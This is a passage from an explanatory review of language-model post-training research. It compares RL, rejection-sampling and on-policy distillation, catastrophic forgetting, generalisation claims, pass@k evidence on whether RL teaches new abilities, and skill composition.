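The most useful part of RL may be that the model trains on its own current attempts, rather than the reward or the update rule. RL's lead over RFT shrinks as RFT's samples get fresher, which fits this idea. One way to test it is to remove the reward, keep the fresh attempts, and measure how much of the benefit remains. Researchers in imitation learning, who train programs to copy an expert, had a method that works this way long before chatbots, and many developers now use a version of it for language models.

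### Errors that build up

A model that trains only on someone else's solutions sees only the situations that arise in those solutions. Suppose a student model trains on solutions from a teacher that never counts 1 as a prime. Its training data then contains no solutions with that mistake, and so no examples of correcting it. If the student makes the mistake, it has to continue from text unlike anything it trained on, so it is more likely to make another.

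Lambert gives the standard result for how fast the student's errors can add up. If the student departs from the teacher on a fraction $\epsilon$ of steps in situations the teacher would reach, its total error over $L$ steps can grow as fast as $\epsilon L^2$. The square comes from the worst case, in which the student never recovers, because a first slip can come at any of the $L$ steps and spoils every step after it. In that case, with one slip per thousand steps, an attempt of 100 steps contains about 5 bad steps on average, and one of 200 steps contains about 19. If each slip spoiled only its own step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

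The older remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross and colleagues published in 2011. The learner acts, and an expert labels every situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The developer adds these labeled examples to the earlier data, retrains the learner on everything, and repeats the process. The learner gets examples of what to do after its own mistakes, and the total error grows only in proportion to $\epsilon L$.

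DAgger uses no reward and updates the model by ordinary supervised learning, so it shows that fresh attempts can help without RL, at least in the kind of task the theory covers. Lambert calls the connection to language models more of an analogy, because the theory treats each action as either right or wrong. A language model can also recover by rechecking its work, as R1-Zero learned to do, so the problem is probably less severe than the worst case.

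### On-policy distillation, token by token

On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models:

1. The student attempts a problem.
2. The teacher processes the attempt and gives, at each position, its own probability for the token the student wrote.
3. The training program subtracts the logarithm of the student's probability from the logarithm of the teacher's. The result is that token's advantage.
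4. A policy-gradient update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

On average, this reduces the reverse KL divergence from the student to the teacher. For a student $\pi_\theta$, a teacher $\pi_T$, and the text so far $s$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \log \pi_T(a \mid s)\big],$$

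where $a$ is the next token and the average is over the tokens the student would choose.

Suppose the student is about to list the primes below 20 and only two tokens are possible, "1" and "2". The student gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The advantage is $\log(0.1/0.6) = -1.79$ if the student writes "1" and $\log(0.9/0.4) = +0.81$ if it writes "2". The reverse KL divergence is $0.6 \times 1.79 - 0.4 \times 0.81 = 0.75$, and it falls to zero as the student's probability of writing "1" falls to 0.1.

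SFT on the teacher's text reduces the forward KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the two models and averages over the teacher's tokens. In this example it is 0.55. The forward and reverse divergences can differ much more than they do here. If the teacher splits evenly between two good openings and the student always uses one of them, the reverse divergence is only 0.69, but the forward divergence is infinite. If the teacher always uses one opening and the student splits evenly, the reverse divergence is infinite and the forward divergence is 0.69. On-policy distillation therefore mostly penalises the student for writing text the teacher wouldn't write, while SFT mostly penalises it for leaving out text the teacher would write.

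GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, but on-policy distillation can single out the step that went wrong. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2025, shows this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student's answer treated the question as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher's probabilities heavily penalised the tokens that began this reasoning, but barely penalised the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text.

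This method addresses Millidge's complaint that RL gets only one number from a long rollout. But the extra information comes from a teacher model that can already do the task, and RL doesn't need such a teacher. The teacher and the model being trained must also divide text into the same tokens, so the method works best within one developer's model family, as Lambert notes.

### Distillation and RL compared

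Thinking Machines Lab took its main comparison from Alibaba's Qwen team. The models in the last two rows each started from a model like the one in the first row.

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation (SFT on a teacher's text) | 55.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| Followed by RL | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

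RL and on-policy distillation both used the student's own attempts, so the difference in training signal explains why distillation scored higher at a tenth of the cost. That comparison leaves out the cost of making the teacher.

Thinking Machines Lab first used SFT to train Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 problems solved by a larger model, which raised its score on AIME 2024 to 60%. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% in about 150 steps. Extrapolating from the SFT results, the company estimates that SFT would have needed about two million problems to reach 70%, and 9 to 30 times as much additional compute as distillation. The higher figure includes the compute needed to generate the solutions. The company didn't run SFT that far or include RL in the comparison.

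Even if the extrapolation is right, fresh attempts may explain only part of on-policy distillation's advantage over SFT. The two methods differ in which model writes the text, but also in the direction of the KL divergence and in how much information the teacher provides. An SFT example contains the tokens the teacher sampled, whereas on-policy distillation uses the teacher's probability for each token the student sampled.

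In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab ran RL on Qwen3-8B-Base for 70 steps, then used the resulting model to teach the original base model. The student caught up with its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, using 50 to 100 times less compute. The company concludes that RL uses most of its compute to search for good strategies, and that a student can learn a strategy with far less compute once RL has found it.

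A variation on the experiment is evidence against the data-generation view, which the original result seems to support. The student came close to the teacher's AIME score after training on 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem. Those attempts can't have contained much mathematics as examples, so most of the information probably came from the teacher's token probabilities. The developer would therefore need the RL-trained policy itself, not just a collection of its solutions.

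### A model as its own teacher

A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to use as a teacher. In 2026, several groups got around this by giving a second copy of the same model extra information. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), the student sees only the problem, while the teacher copy also sees a worked solution. The teacher copy scores each token of the student's attempt, and only the student learns from the scores. The paper's hypothesis is that a model can explain a correct answer more easily than it can find one.

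STaR, described earlier, also shows the model the right answer, but then trains it on the reasoning the informed model writes. In self-distillation, the uninformed model writes the text, so it gets feedback on its own mistakes.

The extra information can also be a short hint. Lambert describes how the company Cursor trained its coding model Composer 2.5. A judge checked the model's attempts for common bugs and inserted a hint where it found one. The model then learned to continue without the hint as it would have with it.

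Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which Shenfeld and others proposed in 2026, needs only a fixed set of example solutions. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's own past weights, and its prompt includes the example solution. Shenfeld and others presented SDFT as a way to learn from examples without losing old abilities. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) later tested that claim against carefully tuned SFT.

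### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

The best-known claim that RL teaches something SFT can't comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to combine four numbers to make 24 in a card game and to find a route through city streets. After a first round of SFT, they gave one copy more SFT and another copy RL, with equal compute.

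The researchers then changed the rules. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the commands changed from compass directions to "left" and "right". The prompt stated the new rule each time. The table shows the share of card games won and the share of correct navigation steps under the new rules.

| Test with new rules | After first SFT (%) | After more SFT (%) | After RL (%) |
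|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

SFT clearly hurt performance, while RL's gains in the card game were small. But SFT and RL differed in both data and objective in this experiment. SFT used expert answers given in a single attempt, while RL used the model's own attempts and let it try again after a message from the verifier. The retries mattered, because in the text version of the card game, RL improved performance under the new rule by about 6 points when the model had ten tries but by only half a point when it had one.

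Chu and colleagues tried SFT on imperfect attempts that included errors and verifier messages. The model still did worse under the new rule, so they concluded that memorisation comes from SFT itself. But the dataset was still fixed, and every prompt in it stated the same rule.

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the collapse and looked for its cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. When the prompt told an SFT-trained Qwen model to use numbers as Sokoban commands, it never succeeded. But it was still using the old commands, such as "up" and "down", and when Lin and colleagues accepted those, it solved 93% of the puzzles. The instructions had never varied during training, so the model had learned to ignore them.

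They therefore varied the instructions in the training prompts. They also tried adding worked reasoning to the answers. The table gives success rates for the Qwen model.

| Training | Sokoban, original commands (%) | Sokoban, numbers as commands (%) | Cards, Chu and colleagues' new rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 98 | 0 | 6 |
| SFT, varied instructions | 91 | 89 | 7 |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100 | 80 | 86 |
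| SFT, both | 100 | 98 | 89 |
| RL | 90 | 69 | 80 |

Lin and colleagues blame the original failure mainly on unvarying prompts, which seems right for Sokoban. But varied prompts barely helped with the original study's card rule, where worked reasoning made the difference. That reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model already trained with RL on the same games. The experiment kept the SFT objective and changed only the data, so it shows that SFT on a fixed dataset can generalise as well as RL, but not that a developer could have made that dataset without RL.

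In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on mathematics improves other kinds of reasoning. RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve non-mathematical tests from 33.8 to 43.8. They then ran SFT on one correct solution per problem, taken either from the RL-trained version of the same model or from a larger model, Qwen3-14B. The RL-trained model's solutions worked better, but neither set matched RL.

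The gap mostly closed when SFT used as many correct solutions as the RL run had produced, about 39,000. It closed completely when Hou and colleagues added about 98,000 wrong attempts to match the total number of attempts in the RL run, even though SFT trains the model to copy them. Hou and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong attempts still contained sound steps. SFT on a mixture with 90% of the data from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B did better than RL.

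Some of this apparent generalisation may only be the model learning to present its answers in a format the scoring program can recognise. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1%. Guessing would give about 10%, so the scoring program probably failed to find most of its answers. The base model scored 9.2% and the RL-trained model 45.7%, a gain too large to come from better reasoning alone.

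Both replies weaken the claim that SFT memorises by nature. So does Lu and colleagues' finding that SFT overtook GRPO on unfamiliar images once they removed the hardest examples. These results also suggest that training examples don't have to come from the current model. In the two text-based studies, a fixed set of examples worked if an RL-trained model wrote much of it.

### Forgetting old abilities

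Fine-tuning can damage abilities the model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used RL and SFT to train a small Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new tasks and keeping old abilities. RL learned the new tasks with almost no loss elsewhere, while SFT damaged old abilities when it reached the same scores. However, the SFT solutions for mathematics and chemistry came from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, so the methods differed in both objective and data source on those tasks.

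They then separated two possible causes by training the model on the chemistry questions in four ways:

| Source of the attempts | Learns from successes only | Also learns from failures |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Other models, saved in advance | SFT | SimPO, which compares right and wrong answers |

The two methods in the top row forgot much less than the two in the bottom row, and learning from failures made little difference. REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 is just SFT on the model's latest successes. On this evidence, RL protects old abilities because its training data comes from the model's own attempts.

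The attempts in the table's top row were both fresh and the model's own, so the table doesn't separate the effects of these two properties. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) does. Training Llama and Qwen models on correct answers that each model had written before training began caused more forgetting than GRPO, at similar gains on the new task. Forgetting fell substantially when the models wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Removing GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model made little difference in most cases, so the penalty doesn't explain RL's advantage.

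Thinking Machines Lab found something similar when it fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the model's own unfiltered answers. This should teach the model nothing, but it got worse at following instructions. The company's explanation is that each batch of answers differs slightly from the model's average behaviour, so training on it shifts the model a little. After that, the saved answers no longer come from the current model.

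On-policy distillation could also repair damage of this kind. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat, which lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation with the original model as the teacher brought the score back up to 83% without any reward for correct answers, and the model kept what it had learned from the documents.

### Does staying close to the base model explain it?

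Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the pattern to how far training moves the model. They argue that, among the many policies that can solve a task, RL tends to find one near the base model. The more a model's outputs on the new task differed from the base model's, as measured by KL divergence, the more it forgot. This difference explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% with language models.

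In the image experiment, a network was shown a handwritten digit, and any digit of the same parity counted as a correct answer. Suppose that for a picture of a 4 the network gives a probability of 0.6 to "4", 0.05 to "0", 0.15 to other even digits, and 0.2 to odd ones. RL can make the network always correct by removing the odd answers and keeping the even ones in proportion. The reverse KL divergence from the base network is then $\log(1/0.8) = 0.22$. If SFT labels every even digit "0", the network has to move much further, to a divergence of $\log(1/0.05) = 3.0$.

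Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated the set of correct labels closest to the base network's own outputs. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. In another test, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched that network on both the new task and the old one. In this simple case, RL's advantage came entirely from the labels the network learned to produce.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that an RL-trained language model kept more of its old abilities than an SFT-trained one, even though its outputs had moved further from the base model's. This contradicts the simple rule that a model forgets more as its outputs move further from the base model's. The SFT-trained model's internal circuits had changed more, so distance between outputs may be only a rough guide to damage inside the model.

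A good match between teacher and student also seems to help. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), two models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from the Qwen family, learned from solutions written by Qwen3-32B. The Gemma student got worse on a much broader range of tests than the Qwen student. The Qwen student also scored higher than the RL-trained models on GPQA Diamond.

### A lower learning rate

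Joshi and colleagues question whether SFT causes much forgetting. They used smaller updates, and in some cases smaller batches, to rerun experiments from the SDFT paper and Chen and colleagues' study. Smaller batches mean more updates in each pass through the data, so the model can still learn the task in small steps.

On the tool-use task, the gentler settings scored 1.03 points lower, which is a single question on the 97-question test, but kept 9.27 points more of the model's other abilities. In the case where Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting, retuned SFT matched GRPO on the new task and lost essentially nothing elsewhere. This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' finding that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but also kept SFT from reaching RL's scores.

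When both methods were tuned to keep old abilities as well as learn the new task, SFT was highly competitive with SDFT. SDFT worked well over a wider range of settings, but it could also cause severe forgetting when the developer chose settings only for the new task. Fresh attempts may therefore make it easier to find settings that work, without being essential.

The objection is weaker against *RL's Razor*, which had already tried many settings and compared the best trade-offs. But its lowest SFT learning rate was 0.00001, and a lower one might have done better. Badly run baselines have misled researchers elsewhere in this debate. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites work showing that bugs in the training software accounted for some methods' reported gains over ordinary SFT followed by RL.

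### Why both views claim fresh attempts

Supporters of the data-generation view can point out that on-policy learning is a choice about which data to train on. A model trained with SFT on its own latest successes forgets about as little as one trained with GRPO, and DAgger gets the benefit of on-policy data without using a reward. Supporters of policy optimisation can answer that the right data changes as the model does, so a developer who keeps collecting new samples from the model is already running a simple form of RL.

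We can test these accounts by saving the attempts a model makes during an RL run and using them to train a fresh copy with SFT. If the attempts matter only as data, the copy should do as well as the RL-trained model. If they have to match the model at each moment, the copy should do worse, because it will not change in the same way as the model that wrote them. Chen and colleagues found that SFT on the saved attempts caused substantially less forgetting than ordinary SFT, so the attempts kept much of their value for a model that hadn't produced them. But producing them still required RL, and protecting old abilities is less demanding than reproducing everything RL taught.

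## Can RL teach what the base model could not already produce?

RL mostly makes a model reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. It can also enable a model to solve some problems that the base model fails hundreds of times in a row, especially on tasks where the base model is weak. It is harder to determine whether there are problems a base model could never solve, because the usual test covers only a fixed number of attempts.

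### What pass@k can show

That test is pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, because $1 - 0.98^{64} \approx 0.73$. A benchmark's pass@k is the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts, averaged over all its problems.

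Suppose a test has one easy problem and one hard one, and RL helps only with the easy one:

| Model | Easy problem, one attempt | Hard problem, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 86% |
| After RL, hard problem unchanged | 90% | 2% | 46% | 86% |
| After RL, hard problem partly lost | 90% | 0.5% | 45% | 64% |

Pass@1 nearly triples in both cases, while pass@64 stays flat in one and drops by 22 points in the other. The drop can happen because the model uses the same parameters for both problems, so training on the easy one may discourage an unusual approach that the hard one needs.

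If RL only makes existing solutions more likely, the base model should catch up as k grows. If RL teaches new solutions, the RL-trained model should keep some of its lead.

### The base model catches up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared other groups' RL-trained models with their base models, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six mathematics benchmarks, and other models on code and on mathematics with images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved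 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that the RL-trained version solved.

A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Yue and colleagues conclude that a model can learn new ways of reasoning from a teacher through distillation, but that RL as developers currently practise it doesn't take a model beyond what its base model can already do.

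They also ran GRPO themselves on Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH:

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 (%) | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 (%) | MATH-500, pass@1 (%) | MATH-500, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

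The first 150 steps brought most of the gain in pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by less than a point on Omni-MATH. The next 300 steps lowered pass@256 by another 4.4 points. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, three finished very slightly above the base model on the Omni-MATH test. The claim that base models "consistently surpass" RL-trained ones at large k is therefore too strong given the paper's own numbers, but no algorithm raised pass@256 by much.

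Chaudhry's GRPO runs didn't raise pass@64 either. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a 30-problem test, those scores would mean 20 and 19 problems solved, so the drop may be a single problem.

### Does pass@k count lucky guesses?

An answer on AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. A high pass@1,024 therefore doesn't necessarily mean good reasoning. Guessing probably helps the base model more than the RL-trained model, since the base model's answers vary more.

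Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the RL-trained model for 23 of its 25. They also removed the AIME problems that the base model could guess without reasoning. Of the hardest ones left, the base model had a sound solution to five of six (leaving out one unclear case) and the RL-trained model to four of six. Guessing is much harder in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests, and the base models caught up with the RL-trained models there too.

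It isn't easy to decide what counts as sound reasoning, though. The paper prints two base-model solutions to AIME problems as examples of correct reasoning. In one of them, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, so the final answer is right. The model used a correct method rather than guessing, but it also needed luck. Lucky guesses probably explain some of the base models' success at large k, but not most of it.

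### Similar gains without training

If RL mainly makes likely solutions more likely, another way of doing that should bring similar gains. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) looked for a method that needs no training or verifier.

The simplest option is to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most probable next token. But this adjusts the probabilities for only one token at a time. Suppose a model opens a solution with method A 40% of the time and always finishes it the same way. It opens with method B the other 60% of the time and splits evenly between three ways of finishing. Squaring the probabilities of the two openings and rescaling them gives B a 69% share. Squaring the probabilities of the four complete solutions instead gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, so A, which leads to the single most likely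 solution, gets 57%.

Karan and Du's method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete text to the fourth power. Doing this exactly would require listing every possible text, so the method approximates it. It generates a draft, picks a random point in it, and regenerates everything after that point. It then keeps or rejects the new version, depending on how probable the two versions are under the base model, and repeats the process.

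| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval (%) | Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 (%) | Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 40.0 | 21.3 |
| Lower temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 47.8 | 58.5 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 50.8 | 73.2 |
| GRPO on mathematics problems | 78.5 | 53.7 | 40.6 | 13.4 |

On mathematics with the Qwen model, power sampling achieved 87% of GRPO's gain, and a lower temperature alone achieved 67%. HumanEval tests programming, and GRPO had not trained the models on that kind of task. The Phi results are weak evidence against RL, because GRPO barely improved that model even on the mathematics it was trained on. Power sampling also kept the base model's variety. On MATH-500, it beat GRPO at every k above 1 and matched the base model at large k.

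Power sampling generates about nine times as many tokens per answer, so RL may still use less compute overall for a model with many users. The result fits neither view of RL well, since most of the gain on these problems required neither updating the model nor scoring its attempts. But the solutions were short, averaging under 700 tokens. Power sampling can only favour text that is already fairly likely under the base model, and R1-Zero rarely stopped to recheck its work until thousands of steps into training.

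### How the average can hide new abilities

Pass@256 can fall even while a model learns to solve new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a problem the model solves in one of eight attempts already has a pass@256 of practically 100%. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can reduce the variety of the model's approaches. Most updates in ordinary RL go to problems with at least one success, so most of the training can only hurt pass@256. The paper slightly overstates this, because a problem with a true success rate of 1% still produces a success in about 8% of groups of eight, and its pass@256 is 92%.

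In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 passes over a set of competition problems and tested on two harder benchmarks. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved.

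When Chen, Zheng and colleagues updated the model only on problems it failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO ignores groups in which every attempt fails, but their method gave each wrong attempt a reward of −1, much as Zhu and colleagues did when they trained on failures alone. MaxRL addresses the same problem by giving more weight to rare successes. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also reports that the losses occur on problems the base model solves only some of the time.

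RL may therefore have taught a model something new even if its pass@256 fell. To find out, researchers have to count the individual problems the model can newly solve and those it can no longer solve.

### Longer training and other tasks

ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, is the best-known attempt to show that RL can teach a model what its base model could not already produce. Its developers, mostly at Nvidia, took a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained it at length with GRPO. They added several measures to keep the model exploring, such as periodically resetting the reference model that limits how far training can drift. *CoScale-RL* (2026) summarises the 2025 paper as claiming that prolonged training can itself extend what a model can do.

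*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, tested this with at least 1,024 attempts per problem and often many more. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL's success rate with one attempt was 96%, compared with 12% for the base model, but with 2,048 attempts both models solved all of them. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the base model 40%. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts tested. Across all tasks, the second version of ProRL solved 48 problems that the base model never solved, and failed on 175 that the base model solved.

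Some of these changes are luck. If both models solve a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, then in a run of that length there is a 23% chance that only the RL-trained model solves it and a 23% chance that only the base model does. Luck produces gains and losses in about equal numbers, so it can't explain why there were 175 losses and only 48 gains, but it does mean that not all 48 gains are proof of new abilities.

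RL did much better in *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications, precise statements of what a program must do. With 256 attempts per problem, the RL-trained model solved 96.3% of the test problems, while the SFT model it started from solved 85.7%. The RL-trained model did better with eight attempts than the SFT model did with 256. The gap between them narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so it might have narrowed further with thousands of attempts.

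Agents that use tools might also gain more from RL, because they can combine steps to do things that no single step achieves. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to look up the director before it can search for the nationality. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 search questions, one with GRPO and the other with SFT on expert examples. They then gave each model 64 attempts at 100 questions of each type.

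| Comparison with the starting model | Attempts per problem | Solved only after RL | Solved only before RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Xuan and colleagues, ProRL on mathematics | 4,096 or 8,192 | 9 | 62 |
| Wu, Xuan and colleagues, ProRL on other tasks | 1,024 to 16,384 | 39 | 113 |
| *AuXSpec* | 256 | 33 | 1 |
| Zhai and colleagues, mathematics without search | 64 | 3 | 3 |
| Zhai and colleagues, two separate searches | 64 | 5 | 1 |
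| Zhai and colleagues, second search depends on the first | 64 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues present the last row as evidence that RL expands what agents can do. But the five-to-one split could be luck, since six fair coin tosses come out at least that lopsided 22% of the time. The RL-trained agent also did slightly worse than the base model with a single attempt, 33.5% against 36.3%, which is surprising because RL trains a model to succeed in one attempt. The comparison with SFT is stronger evidence. On the dependent searches, the RL-trained agent solved nine questions that the SFT agent never solved, and missed only one that the SFT agent solved. But the SFT agent learned from expert examples rather than its own successes, so the comparison doesn't show how RFT would have performed.

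*AuXSpec* is therefore the best evidence here that RL can teach what the base model could not already produce, and ProRL's gains outside mathematics also support this. Qwen models are already strong at mathematics before RL, so RL probably has the least to add in that subject.

### Is anything really out of reach?

A language model gives every possible token a probability above zero, so in principle it can write any text. Tests often rule this out by excluding the least likely tokens. Yue and colleagues, for example, sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. Even without this cut-off, a solution with a probability of one in ten billion is too rare to find in practice. The useful question is whether RL can make a model regularly produce solutions that the base model would never produce in any realistic number of samples.

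RL could do so through many small updates. A solution might depend on ten separate good decisions, each of which the base model makes 10% of the time. The whole solution then has a probability of $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion, and the base model would need about seven billion attempts for an even chance of finding it. If easier problems reward each decision on its own, and RL raises each probability to 90%, the probability of the whole solution rises to $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$, even though the model never had to find the whole solution by chance. Repeated rounds of RFT could do the same, so this argument supports repeated sampling but doesn't favour a particular update.

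The argument fails when nothing rewards the intermediate steps. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and makes eight attempts each time the problem comes up, it succeeds only about once every 1,250 times. The survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes the limits of base models as "largely unbreached" and attributes this to the huge number of possible outputs, the scarcity of rewards, and the reliance on the model's own attempts.

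A little help from a teacher model may be enough for RL to take a model beyond what its base model could produce. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed to solve them. They picked 20 near the limit of its ability, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to them, and then ran GRPO, repeating the cycle three times. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The new ideas came from the teacher, but the method used only 20 problems per round, far fewer than full distillation uses.

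### Combining old skills into new ones

Experiments on combining skills test the small-steps argument directly. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented functions that transform strings of letters, so that the model couldn't have seen them in pretraining. The researchers taught the model what each function does, then ran RL on problems that apply one function to the result of another. The model learned to handle pairs it hadn't practised and chains of more than two functions. Ordinary next-token training on the same data taught it neither. The skill also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations.

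In a blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues explain that RL on the separate functions didn't teach the model to combine them. Similarly, in *OMEGA* (2025), RL made models better at individual mathematical skills but brought no improvement on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. Models seem to need practice at combining skills. In *Composition-RL* (2026), adding two-part problems to the training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58% to 78%. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora found that what models learned from RL on Countdown puzzles carried over to larger puzzles and to arrangements of operations that weren't in the training.

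In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found tighter limits. They replaced the numbers 0 to 10 with arbitrary symbols and gave a small Qwen model two kinds of problem. In one, the model applies a list of operations to a number, and in the other it recovers the starting number from the result. Working forwards suits the first kind and working backwards suits the second, though either strategy can solve both. The model learned one or both strategies through SFT on problems of two to five steps, then trained with RL on problems of six to nine steps. The table shows accuracy on the longer problems.

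| Strategies in the SFT data | Find the result: before RL (%) | Find the result: after RL (%) | Find the start: before RL (%) | Find the start: after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 97.1 | 99.3 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Backwards only | 11.9 | 11.6 | 38.9 | 96.0 |
| Both | 64.3 | 97.1 | 27.1 | 94.1 |

RL taught the model to choose the right strategy when it knew both, and made the backward strategy much more reliable. The model never developed the missing strategy, even though it solved about a tenth of the unsuitable problems and so had some successes to learn from.

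The same study contradicts Yuan and colleagues on combining skills. RL improved the model on chains of three to five problems only if SFT had already included chains of two. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues let the model practise on short combinations during RL, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started RL with chains of at least three. A model that has never linked two problems may almost never get a chain of three right, and so get little reward to learn from. Running RL on chains of two first would test this.

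### The era of experience

David Silver, a key developer of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on RL, expect RL to go well beyond what people already know. In their 2025 essay on the "era of experience", they write that the knowledge AI can extract from human data in mathematics, coding and science "is rapidly approaching a limit" (Crouse, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, 2025). They argue that better data has to come from agents acting in an environment and learning from the results, because this data improves as the agents do. They expect it to dwarf the human data that today's systems use (TechTalks, *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?*, 2025).

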